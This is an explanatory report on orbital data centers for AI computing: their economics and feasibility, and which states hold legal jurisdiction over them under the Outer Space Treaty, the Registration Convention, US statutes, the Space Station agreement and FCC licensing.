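# Governing AI Computing Beyond National Territory: Jurisdiction over Data Centers Abroad and in Orbit

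## What is being built in orbit, and what is jurisdiction?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, and nearly all of these sit in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose main purpose is computing for customers, whereas most satellites relay signals or observe the Earth. American and Chinese organizations have put small test versions into orbit, and the rocket company SpaceX plans a constellation of up to a million satellites.

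The plans raise a legal question because governments usually regulate a computer through the territory where it is located. The state where a data center stands can tax it, inspect it or cut off its power. A satellite passes over dozens of countries in a day, through space that no state owns. The law already has rules for ships on the high seas and for companies that work abroad. How far those rules apply to computers in orbit depends on what companies are building and on what lawyers mean by jurisdiction.

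### Why companies want to compute in orbit

The main reason to put data centers in orbit is energy. Many of the planned constellations would use a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit, which passes close to the poles and keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. Satellites in this orbit follow the line between day and night, so they spend very little time in the Earth's shadow. A solar panel there yields roughly three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by Forethought, a research organization that works on the consequences of advanced AI.

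The other reason to build in orbit is delay on the ground. In many parts of the United States, a new data center can wait up to five years for a grid connection. Local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of American projects by mid-2025, according to an industry estimate that Forethought cites. An orbital operator needs no zoning approval. It deals with a few federal agencies, and once they have approved a constellation, it can keep launching. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* lists avoiding zoning and permitting battles among the project's aims, so part of the commercial appeal is jurisdictional. The size of that part is uncertain. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, brought a site in Memphis online in 122 days, and Forethought concludes that permits and grid queues are a growing problem but do not yet stop anyone from building.

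Governments have their own reasons for putting data centers in orbit. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, recommends orbital computing as a way to keep sensitive American workloads physically separate, and describes China's program as part of a wider military and intelligence strategy.

### What has flown and what is planned

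The hardware in orbit is still small. In November 2025, Starcloud, a start-up in Washington state, launched a 60 kg test satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centers on the ground. The next month, Starcloud used the chip to run Google's open model Gemma and to train a very small language model. In China, ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab have launched 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation and have run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit.

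Google followed at the start of October 2026, when *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026) announced the launch of a satellite the company had built with the imaging firm Planet. The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and uses about one kilowatt of solar power. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, Google describes Suncatcher as research and does not call it a data center.

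SpaceX's constellation, Starmind, is still being designed and built. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, approved it in November 2026, and *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) puts the first launch in 2027. Nvidia has designed a server rack for it with 72 AI chips, whereas the Starcloud and Google satellites carry five in total. Most of the planned sizes in the table come from *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), a survey for the Secure World Foundation, which works on space safety.

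| Project | Operator | Known to have flown | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | Starcloud (US) | One satellite, one H100 chip | 88,000 satellites |
| Three-Body | ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (China) | 12 satellites | 2,800 satellites |
| Suncatcher | Google and Planet (US) | One satellite, four TPUs | Two more in 2027; a reference design of 81 |
| Starmind | SpaceX (US) | None | Up to 1,000,000 satellites |
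| Project Sunrise | Blue Origin (US) | None | 51,600 satellites |
| Stampede | Cowboy Space (US) | None | 20,000 satellites |

About 15,000 active satellites circled the Earth in May 2026, so Starmind alone would multiply the number more than sixtyfold. New Atlas reports that each of its satellites would measure 70 to 75 meters across with its panels open and generate up to 250 kilowatts. At peak, four thousand satellites would generate one gigawatt, and a million would generate 250 gigawatts. All the data centers in the United States drew about 20 gigawatts on average in 2023, according to a calculation in *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) based on official estimates.

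### What it would cost

Whether the last column of that table ever fills depends mostly on the price of launch. Forethought's model, published in May 2026, compares the cost of building and running one gigawatt of compute for five years on the ground and in orbit. It uses the same $25.6 billion cost for computing hardware in every case, so the difference comes from the other costs. These are buildings, power, cooling and staff on the ground, and solar panels, radiators, the satellite body and launch in orbit.

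In the median orbital case, with launch at $100 per kilogram, the total comes to $35.0 billion, against $37.6 billion for a data center on the grid. The orbital total is $48.2 billion with launch at $250 per kilogram, and $30.3 billion at $50 with much lighter hardware. Launch costs about $1,500 per kilogram today, so the price would have to fall about fifteenfold for rough parity. Even then, the median case would be only 7 percent cheaper than the grid and 5 percent cheaper than a ground site with its own solar panels and gas turbines ($36.8 billion), which is well inside the uncertainty of a model like this.

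The $100 figure comes from a calculation about Starship, SpaceX's new two-stage rocket. Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build and $5 million to fly. If SpaceX throws the whole rocket away after carrying 200 tonnes, each kilogram costs about $475. If both stages fly ten times, the build cost falls to $9 million a flight, the total to $14 million, and with a payload of 150 tonnes each kilogram costs about $93. (This is the cost to SpaceX. A rival would pay whatever SpaceX charges.)

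When the study came out, SpaceX had never caught or reflown Starship's upper stage. Starship has since reached orbit on its 14th test flight and released 26 communications satellites, despite an early engine shutdown on each stage, according to Universe Today's *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*. The partisan site Freedom Bunker also reports, in *FCC Clears Musk’s Million-Satellite AI Empire In Heavens As Dems Signal Moratoriums* (2026), that SpaceX caught an upper stage in mid-November. If so, that is real progress, but the $93 figure depends on each upper stage flying ten times.

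Chip failures also raise the cost of computing in orbit. About 9 percent of AI chips fail each year. Technicians can replace them on the ground but not in orbit, where only 62 percent (0.91⁵) of the original compute is left after five years. Forethought therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips.

According to the study, inference, the running of a finished model for its users, will probably move to orbit before training does. Each user's request is independent, so one satellite can answer it alone. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, and commercial laser links between satellites carry only 1 to 100 gigabits per second, which is orders of magnitude too little. Google proposes flying satellites within about a kilometer of each other, where links of 1 to 2 terabits per second may be possible, but nobody has yet shown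 this in orbit.

Forethought thinks orbital data centers are unlikely to hold a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030. In its slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts of capacity are launched during 2031, by which time data centers on the ground may already have added 100 gigawatts. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030, but this would require more than 10,000 launches in a year. SpaceX's record is 165 orbital flights in a year, according to Wall.

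### Doubts about feasibility

Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is harder on the economics. He writes the condition for competing with data centers on the ground as an inequality:

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_ground

Here L is the cost of launching a kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m is the number of kilograms in orbit needed for each kilowatt of computing. The next two terms cover communications and operations, and the right-hand side, C_ground, is the cost of infrastructure for the same kilowatt on the ground. Turyshev takes m as about 40 and C_ground as $10,000 to $40,000. Dividing C_ground by m leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for launch and construction together, before subtracting the costs of communications and operations. Launch alone, at the public price for Falcon 9, SpaceX's current rocket, costs 3.4 to 13.5 times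 that amount. Turyshev's second condition is that the work must not move more data to and from the ground than the links can carry.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A launch cost of $100 per kilogram would fit under Turyshev's ceiling and leave $150 to $900 per kilogram for building the satellite. It is unclear whether anyone can manufacture computing satellites that cheaply, and Forethought concedes that no mass-production line for such hardware exists. Google's engineers expect a longer wait than Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, who has spoken of two or three years. Their design paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), projects that launch prices will fall from $3,600 per kilogram to less than $200 by about 2035 if SpaceX keeps cutting prices at its historical rate and launches some 370,000 more tonnes, the equivalent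 of about 1,800 Starship flights.

In a vacuum, a data center can shed heat only by radiation. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) cites a calculation that one orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators (about 200,000 square meters). That area alone doesn't show whether cooling is practical, because the area needed depends on the size of the data center. At the 2,500 square meters per megawatt that Turyshev derives, it would cool about 80 megawatts. Forethought estimates that radiators would make up 2 to 4.5 percent of total cost, but acknowledges that the panels it assumes have never flown.

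SpaceX's numbers look optimistic by comparison. New Atlas reports that each Starmind satellite will have 110 square meters of radiator for up to 250 kilowatts, or about 2,270 watts per square meter. Forethought's formula gives 866 watts per square meter with panels at 40°C and 1,485 at 80°C. Either the satellites will mostly run well below peak power or their radiators will have to run very hot.

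Measurements from orbit are scarce. In *AI Infrastructure in Space*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report telemetry from BUPT-1, a Chinese university satellite, on which heat and available energy limited use of the onboard computer. They describe large orbital data centers as visions that have not yet been proven practical. Shi and Christensen point out that SpaceX told investors of "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies" in the filing for its share offering, while asking for speed in its application to the FCC. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) finds space data centers technically feasible now but not yet competitive on cost, which seems a fair reading of the evidence. The legal questions currently concern a few test satellites, and will concern an industry only if launch and manufacturing both become far cheaper.

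### The three powers of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, things and events, and lawyers divide it into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of a state's courts to judge disputes about that conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance, for instance by arresting someone or seizing a machine. A state can pass a law about conduct on the other side of the world, but its police cannot enforce it there unless the other state agrees.

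A state that wants its rules to cover something needs a connecting factor, a fact that ties the thing to that state. Four grounds matter most for computers. (International law recognizes a few others, such as the universal jurisdiction over piracy.)

Territory is the oldest and least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state governs what happens on its soil, and governments commonly rely on this for data centers, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) notes in a review of 775 facilities outside the United States. Nationality lets a state bind its own citizens and companies wherever they act. An American company that runs a data center in Malaysia remains subject to American law, and the same review describes such operators as jurisdictional "hooks" into data centers abroad.

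Under the effects principle, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home. In 1945, in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, an American appeals court used this principle to apply US antitrust law to a quota agreement that foreign aluminum producers had made outside the country. The narrower protective principle covers acts abroad that threaten the state itself, such as spying on it or forging its currency, even if they have not yet caused harm.

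Several states can therefore have good claims over one machine at the same time. In orbit, no state has a claim based on territory, but the other three kinds of claim remain. But claiming jurisdiction does not necessarily give a state control of the equipment or the data, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* argues in the case of data centers on the ground.

### The Lotus judgment

The classic statement of that difference comes from the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for what he had done aboard a French ship outside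 Turkish waters.

The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to show a rule that allowed the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In September 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

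The court was stricter about enforcement than about the other powers. It held that, without a rule that permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". But it found that international law leaves states wide discretion to make rules for conduct abroad and to judge that conduct at home. The officer had acted on a French ship, but the deaths had occurred on a Turkish one, which the court treated like Turkish territory for this purpose, and that was enough of a connection. Turkey had also arrested him in its own port. If the *Lotus* had sailed to Marseille instead, Turkey could have had the same law, but it could not have arrested him there without a rule permitting it.

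States disliked the judgment's result for collisions and reversed it by treaty. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state may prosecute in such cases. Most lawyers today also expect a state to show a genuine connection, not just the absence of a prohibition. The judgment's strict limits on enforcement still stand, which is why making a rule for a computer abroad is easier than enforcing it.

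A dispute over Yahoo shows how this works with servers. In 2000 two French associations sued the American company in Paris because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia for sale on its auction site, contrary to French law. The servers were in the United States, but the Paris court took the case because the harm occurred in France. That November it ordered Yahoo to block French users or face a penalty of 100,000 francs a day. France had made a rule and judged a breach of it, but it would have needed an American court's help to collect the money in California. Yahoo sued there, and in 2001 a federal judge declared the order unenforceable on free-speech grounds. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's suit in 2006 without settling whether the French order could ever bind the company in the United States.

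Yahoo had by then banned most such items from its auctions, and denied that the French order was the reason. The location of its servers did not exempt the company from French law, but France's ability to enforce that law was limited because Yahoo kept its money and managers elsewhere.

### A legal vacuum, or law enough already?

One claim about orbit is that it is a legal vacuum. Jurisdiction on the ground rests mostly on territory, so in orbit a company could place its computers beyond the reach of any government that might object. Three sources come close to this claim, though none says that no law applies. Forethought warns that AI developers could exploit "jurisdictional ambiguities around compute in space". Tokos says that SpaceX and others can exploit regulatory gaps, though she is thinking mainly of poor coordination among American agencies. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence*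 (2026), an engineering paper, observes that data may originate in one jurisdiction, cross satellites registered under others and reach a user in yet another, while existing regulations are designed for fixed servers on the ground.

The other claim is that existing law already covers orbital computing. Under the space treaties, the state that registers a satellite retains jurisdiction over it. The satellite's operator has a nationality, and its customers live in countries with their own laws. The launch pads and ground stations are on some state's territory, where its police can reach them. On this view, an orbital data center is subject to several legal systems from launch, and any remaining gaps are matters of detail or political will.

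## Whose law applies on board a satellite?

Two short UN treaties contain most of the rules that decide whose law applies on board a satellite. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets the basic rules for activities in space, and more than 110 states have joined it, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The Registration Convention of 1975 adds rules on which state must list a satellite in its register. *Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (United Nations, 2002) contains the text of both. They were written long before anyone planned to sell computing from orbit, but they cover any object that a state or company launches there.

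Suppose an American company launches a satellite from Texas. The United States registers the satellite, and the company uses it to run an AI model for a French client whose customers are in India. Three countries are connected to what happens on board, and the satellite also flies over dozens of others.

### What the Outer Space Treaty provides

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes outer space free for all states to use. Under Article II, outer space "is not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means. A state therefore cannot own an orbit, however long its satellites have been there, or the space above its land. Article III requires states to follow other international law in space.

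Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether an agency or a company carries them out. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let private firms in. A company's activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". In the example, the US government must approve the American company's activities and supervise them for as long as the satellite operates. Article VI doesn't specify what a government must check, so each state decides how closely to look at the computing itself.

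Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that has a space object on its registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control over such object", and over any people on board. The rule resembles the one for ships, which are subject to the law of their flag state on the high seas. Some lawyers call this jurisdiction quasi-territorial, because the state can apply its law inside the object much as it would in its own territory.

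Under the same article, going into space does not change who owns an object or its parts. Ownership is therefore separate from jurisdiction. In the example, the owner and the registry are both American, but a satellite can have its owner in one country and its registry in another.

### One registry for each satellite

Under the Registration Convention, only a launching state can be a satellite's state of registry. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. The United States qualifies in the example because the rocket left from Texas.

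If the company had bought a launch from French Guiana instead, France would also have been a launching state. Under Article II of the convention, the launching states "shall jointly determine which one of them shall register the object". Only one may register it, since two registries would give two governments jurisdiction and control over the same satellite. The launching states may also make a separate agreement about jurisdiction and control, so France and the United States could choose an American registry and still agree that French authorities would handle certain matters on board.

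The state of registry then reports the satellite to the UN, which keeps a public register. The state must give the names of the launching states, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic shape of the orbit, and the object's "general function". A government could meet the last requirement by entering "computing", without naming the owner, the chips or the model.

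### What each state may do

The United States has all three powers of jurisdiction over the satellite in the example. Congress can forbid the company to run a certain model in orbit, and a federal court can decide whether the company did so. Officials can enforce the ban without reaching the satellite, by going to the company's control center and ordering the staff to shut the computer down.

Because the client is French, France can forbid it to send certain data to the satellite and fine the client for disobeying. India has authority because the service has customers on its territory. It can set conditions for any service offered to them, order Indian networks to block the service, and close a ground station on Indian soil. Neither country may take over the satellite, for instance by transmitting its own commands, because control belongs to the United States. They would have to ask the United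 States for help or put pressure on the companies.

In their guide for lawyers who advise satellite operators, *In orbit*, Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) treat the law of the state of registry as the first layer and expect other states to make overlapping or competing claims on top of it. That seems right, though the other states' claims concern people and businesses on the ground and don't overlap with the state of registry's claim to control the satellite itself.

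### Does a satellite change jurisdiction as it flies?

Some commentators describe a much less stable arrangement. Loring, a partner at the American law firm Jones Walker, writes in *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) that a satellite in low orbit passes over "every jurisdiction on Earth every 90-120 minutes". In his example, an American orbital data center processes Europeans' personal data, and China and Russia assert that their laws apply while it passes overhead.

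The description of the orbit is inaccurate. A satellite circles the Earth in roughly 90 to 120 minutes, but each time it passes over only a narrow strip of the surface. A satellite that stays above the equator, for example, never flies over Europe.

Flying over a country does not bring a satellite under that country's law. A state has sovereignty over its airspace, so a foreign airliner needs permission to enter. But Article II of the Outer Space Treaty excludes sovereignty in outer space, and Article I leaves states free to use it. Governments had accepted this in practice before the treaty. The Soviet Union did not ask permission for Sputnik to cross other countries in 1957, and no government protested. No treaty sets the height at which airspace ends, but proposals usually put it at around 100 kilometers, and a satellite has to fly well above that to stay up for long.

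If China or Russia claimed authority during an overflight, it would contradict a treaty it has joined. India can regulate what the model does for residents of India because they live there, even when the satellite is over Brazil.

In December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and other equatorial countries tried to extend their territory into orbit. In the Bogotá Declaration, reprinted by Japan's space agency, JAXA, as *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), they claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above them. A satellite in this orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, circles the Earth once per rotation, so it stays over one point on the equator. Positions there are scarce and valuable for communications, and the equatorial countries feared that richer countries would take them all.

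They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity, and so is a natural resource of the countries below and not part of outer space. They added that no treaty defines outer space, so nobody could show that Article II applied to the orbit. They were right about the missing definition, but their gravity argument would also apply to every other orbit around the Earth, since all of them depend on the Earth's gravity.

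Even this claim would not have covered most of the planned data centers, which are to fly in low orbits. The declaration required a satellite stationed permanently above an equatorial state to have that state's permission and follow its law. *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* points out that the declaration accepted the free transit of satellites passing over.

According to *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002), governments debated the claim at radio conferences in the 1980s but did not take it seriously, and by 2002 Colombia was asking for fairer access to the orbit instead. The subject came up again in 2015 at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite positions. The conference documents show that after a declaration by Colombia, 17 states, including the United States, France,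 Germany and Japan, put on record that such claims "cannot be recognized".

### Does the launching state supervise?

Vishal Sharma, an advocate for AI governance, writes in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that Article VI keeps a satellite under the authorization and supervision of its "Launching State", but the treaty's wording is "appropriate State Party". Article VII covers launching states and makes them liable for damage their space objects cause.

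The two are easy to confuse because one government is often both. But suppose a French company buys a launch from Texas for a satellite that France will register. The United States would license the launch and is a launching state because the rocket left from its territory. France would have to supervise the computing afterwards because a French company is carrying it out. If Sharma's reading were correct, the United States would have to supervise that company for years because the rocket took off from Texas, and any country with a busy spaceport would regulate much of the world's satellite industry.

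The treaty does not define "appropriate", which is a weakness. The natural candidates are the state whose company operates the satellite, the state from which the company operates it, and the state of registry. More than one may be appropriate. If the French company controlled its satellite from Luxembourg, both France and Luxembourg would have reason to supervise it, and each might assume that the other was doing so.

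An American court can order the American company to hand over records it can download from the satellite in the example, so Sharma's warning that orbital servers could operate beyond the reach of any subpoena is wrong for that satellite. His claim that the treaty does not oblige a state to enforce other countries' privacy laws is stronger. An Indian regulator would still need American cooperation if neither company had staff or assets in India.

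### Jurisdiction without a rule

A state may have jurisdiction over a satellite and still have no law that applies there. Article VIII allows the United States to make rules for what happens on board but contains no such rules. Whether an existing American statute applies in orbit depends on what Congress intended when it passed the statute, and for most statutes Congress never considered the question.

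American courts apply the presumption against extraterritoriality to such questions. Unless Congress shows a contrary intent, they assume that a statute "is meant to apply only within the territorial jurisdiction of the United States". The Supreme Court quoted this formula in *Smith v. United States* (1993), a case about Antarctica, where the United States recognizes no sovereign, as in outer space.

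John Smith worked as a carpenter at McMurdo Station for a contractor of the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. On a day off, he and two companions left a marked hiking route to cross a snow field, and he fell into a crevasse and died. His widow sued the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act for failing to warn of the danger. The Act allows people to sue the United States for the negligence of its employees but excludes claims "arising in a foreign country".

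She lost eight to one. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that "country" can mean a region, whether or not it has a government. The act also makes the government liable according to the law of the place where the negligence occurred, and Antarctica had no such law. He wrote that the presumption resolved any remaining doubt against her. Her lawyers had argued that the presumption exists only to prevent clashes with foreign law, and that no foreign law governed the snow field, but the court applied it anyway. This matters for orbit because the absence of a competing sovereign is evidently not enough to make an American statute apply.

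In his dissent, Justice Stevens described Antarctica as one of "three vast sovereignless places", along with outer space and the high seas, and expected similar accidents in space. He argued that Antarctica was not without law, because Mrs. Smith lived in Oregon and a state's authority over its own people allowed a court to apply Oregon law.

*Smith* is a limited guide to orbital computing. It concerned a law permitting suits against the government, which courts read narrowly, and it arose in Antarctica rather than on an American-registered machine. A judge could hold that a satellite under US jurisdiction and control falls within the "territorial jurisdiction" of the United States. A 1923 shipping case suggests caution, however. In *Cunard v. Mellon*, the Supreme Court held that national Prohibition did not cover American ships on the high seas, although Congress clearly had the power to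 extend it to them.

The presumption has grown stronger since. Clopton (2011) lists *Smith* among several decisions that the court built on in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), where it refused to apply American securities law to shares bought on foreign exchanges. *The Extraterritorial Application of Federal Criminal Statutes* (2018) also describes the presumption in recent cases as strong. Its application to criminal law is less settled. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the court allowed the prosecution of men who had plotted at sea and in Brazil to defraud a shipping corporation owned by the US government. Lower courts still disagree about how far this exception to the presumption extends.

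The presumption probably matters less for the company in the example than this history suggests. Since *Morrison*, courts also ask what conduct a statute is mainly concerned with, and they apply the statute if that conduct took place in the United States. The satellite has no crew, and staff in Texas choose the model, sign the contract with the French client and send the commands. A statute that regulates those actions applies to them as it would to any other business in Texas. Statutes that regulate where a machine stands or where a process runs are harder to apply.

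### Two statutes that extend to spacecraft

Patent law depends on where an invention is used, and a US patent normally gives its owner rights only within the United States. In 1990 Congress expressly extended those rights to some objects in space by adding section 105 to the patent code. Under that section, published in govinfo's *Title 35—Patents*, making, using or selling an invention in outer space on an object "under the jurisdiction or control of the United States" counts as doing so within the United States. If the company in the example used a rival's patented cooling system on its satellite, the rival could sue as though the satellite were a building in Texas.

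Section 105 exempts any space object or component on a foreign state's registry from American patent law, unless the United States and that state have agreed otherwise. The choice of registry can therefore determine whether a patent is enforceable on board. According to the patent lawyers Stevens and Hopfinger, the United States is the only country that generally applies its patent law to its space objects. A French patent may therefore be of little use against a satellite on the French registry.

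Criminal law fits uncrewed satellites less well. Some federal criminal laws, such as those against murder and assault, apply throughout the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States". Section 7 of the criminal code, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lists the places this covers, including American ships and military land. Congress added space vehicles on the US registry to the list in 1981, the year the Space Shuttle first flew.

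The addition covers a vehicle only while it is "in flight". Flight begins when all external doors close on Earth "following embarkation" and ends when one opens on Earth to let people off. A computing satellite fits this definition poorly because nobody boards it, and most satellites burn up in the atmosphere without ever opening a door on Earth. A prosecutor could still argue that a satellite is a vehicle in flight, but courts tend to interpret unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

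Another paragraph covers any place "outside the jurisdiction of any nation" if the offender or the victim is American. It may not apply to a registered satellite either, because the satellite is under the jurisdiction of its state of registry.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrows this gap, because the crimes people are likely to commit against a satellite are computer crimes. The Act covers computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communications. If a hacker broke into a satellite and stole an AI model, prosecutors could use the Act without settling what counts as a door under the federal statute that extends criminal jurisdiction to spacecraft.

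### The Space Station's answer

The International Space Station shows how governments can fill such gaps by agreement. Fifteen governments signed a treaty on the station in January 1998, the *Agreement among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1998). The station's five partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, and a group of eleven European states acting through the European Space Agency (ESA). They divided legal authority over the station by module instead of putting the whole station under one country's law.

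Under Article 5, each partner registers the modules and other elements it supplies and keeps jurisdiction and control over them. It also keeps jurisdiction over its nationals anywhere on the station. An American astronaut therefore remains under American jurisdiction even in the Japanese laboratory, which is under Japanese jurisdiction. Because these two rules can conflict, the agreement specifies which one governs particular subjects.

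For patents and other intellectual property, Article 21 treats an activity in a module as occurring only in the territory of the state that registered the module, regardless of who carries it out. If the American astronaut uses a patented process in the Japanese laboratory, the use legally takes place in Japan.

ESA is not a state and has no patent law, so any of the European partner states may treat an event in the European laboratory as having happened on its own territory. This could have exposed one user to lawsuits in several countries. Under the agreement, an owner who holds the same rights in several European states therefore cannot recover twice for one infringement. A license valid in one of those states also protects the user in the others.

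Article 22 bases criminal jurisdiction on nationality, so the alleged offender's own state may prosecute. Another partner state can ask for consultations if the victim is its national, or if the act took place in or damaged its module. That state may then prosecute if, within 90 days, the alleged offender's state either consents or fails to give assurances that it will put the case to its own prosecutors.

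A shared orbital data center could copy much of this arrangement. Each rack of computers could count as a module with its own registry, and an agreement could assign data protection to one state and computer crime to another. The station's partners also agreed that owning or registering a module does not imply ownership of the data that people produce in it (Article 6).

But the station's partners had advantages that a commercial operator would lack. The modules are few, large and permanently attached, so everyone knows where an event took place. The partners also control who comes aboard. If a company from a non-partner country wants to use a module or own equipment on the station, the other partners must agree. A company that sells computing to anyone who can pay could hardly seek such agreement for every customer.

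### Hosted computers, moving workloads and sales in orbit

Suppose the French client buys its own computer and pays the American company to carry it on the satellite. The Registration Convention defines a space object to include its component parts, so on the ordinary reading the computer comes under US jurisdiction along with everything else on board. The client still owns it under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. France may also have to authorize and supervise the client under Article VI, because running a computer in orbit seems to count as a French national activity.

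Each government could then stop the computer by acting on its own company. The United States could order the operator to cut the power, and France could order the client to stop using it. Access to the data is harder. If American officials demanded a copy and the client held the only encryption key in Paris, US jurisdiction over the hardware would do little to help them read the data. The two governments could avoid the conflict by agreeing in advance who has authority over the computer. The Registration Convention allows such agreements among launching states, though it is debatable whether France would become a launching state because one of its companies had bought space for a computer.

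Workloads that move between satellites raise a problem that the treaties do not address. Jurisdiction under Article VIII attaches to objects, and data is not an object. If the American satellite is busy, it might pass a request from India by laser to a satellite on Japan's registry, which computes half of the answer and sends the remaining work to one registered in Luxembourg. The computing would then have moved through three jurisdictions in perhaps a second. The jurisdiction changes because the work passes between satellites on different registries, regardless of which countries are below.

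An American appeals court considered a similar problem on the ground in *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005). The owner of patents on wireless email had sued the maker of the BlackBerry, whose messages passed through a relay in Canada. The court held that customers had used the patented system in the United States, because they controlled it and benefited from it there. But it held that nobody had infringed the patented method there, because one of its steps took place in Canada. By the same reasoning, a company might avoid infringing an American method patent by performing a single step on the Japanese satellite.

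The problem is still hypothetical. It does not arise in a constellation with one operator and one registry, and the largest planned constellations each have a single operator. It would arise in practice if operators began to trade spare capacity, as electricity companies do. They would then need either a rule that does not depend on the data's path, such as one based on the location of the customer or the operator, or a reliable log of which satellite did what. The Space Station's rule for European licenses is another possible model, because under that rule it doesn't matter which of several states claims the event.

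Finally, suppose that the American company sells the satellite to a Brazilian one after three years in orbit, and the new owner moves the control center to Brazil. The registration cannot move with it, because only a launching state can be the state of registry and Brazil had no part in the launch. The United States therefore keeps legal jurisdiction and control over the satellite, and American patent law continues to apply on board. As a launching state, the United States can also still be liable for damage the satellite causes. Brazil has to authorize and supervise the new operator under Article VI.

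The result would be different if the Brazilian company had ordered the satellite before launch and taken it over once it was in orbit. Brazil could then argue that it had procured the launch, which would make it a launching state and allow it to register the satellite. In *Article VIII*, a legal commentary on that part of the treaty, Schmidt-Tedd and Mick therefore distinguish delivery in orbit from a transfer of ownership in orbit.

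For later sales, the UN General Assembly recommended in 2007 that the state of registry report the date of the change and the name of the new owner or operator. Other governments then know whom to contact, but a recommendation cannot transfer jurisdiction to Brazil. Until the two governments reach an agreement, the United States has the legal right to control the satellite, although the people who can switch it off are in Brazil.

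## Who licenses orbital data centers, and what do they check?

The Outer Space Treaty requires the United States to authorize and supervise what its companies do in orbit, but Congress has not given that job to any one agency. Three federal agencies each license part of a commercial mission.

| Agency | What it licenses | What it checks | Does it look at the computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Use of radio | Interference, collision risk, disposal of old satellites | No |
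| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Launch and reentry | Public safety, national security, foreign policy | Possibly, before launch |
| Department of Commerce | Taking images of the Earth | National security | No |

The FCC has the most say, because its license covers a satellite for as long as the satellite operates. The FAA's role mostly ends once the rocket has delivered its payload, and the Commerce Department's imaging license matters only if the satellite photographs the Earth.

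### Why a radio regulator decides

Every satellite needs radio, at least so its operator can steer it. The Radio Regulations, a treaty on the use of frequencies, bar private companies from running a transmitter without a license from their government. American companies get theirs from the FCC. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the FCC to grant a license only if it finds that doing so serves the public interest. The FCC can therefore prevent the launch of any American commercial satellite by refusing it a license.

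The FCC has used its authority over spectrum to regulate more than radio. Since 2004 it has required operators to limit debris, arguing that collisions threaten communications satellites. In July 2026 Brian Babin and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee, told the FCC that collision-avoidance rules exceeded that authority. The commissioners unanimously adopted the rules the next day, and the chairman, Brendan Carr, defended them as an extension of the FCC's duty to protect communications (Broadband Breakfast, *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order*, 2026). The rules are part of an overhaul that, according to the FCC (2026), sets "bright-line criteria" for when an application serves the public interest and requires operators to share data on where their satellites are.

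Radio licensing is an awkward basis for regulating a data center. The Radio Regulations cover frequencies up to 3,000 gigahertz, and the lasers that link satellites operate at around 200,000 gigahertz, so no radio license covers them. SpaceX told the FCC that Starmind would send nearly all of its traffic by laser and use radio mainly as a backup for commanding the satellites. The FCC therefore regulates the constellation through a radio link that would carry little of its traffic.

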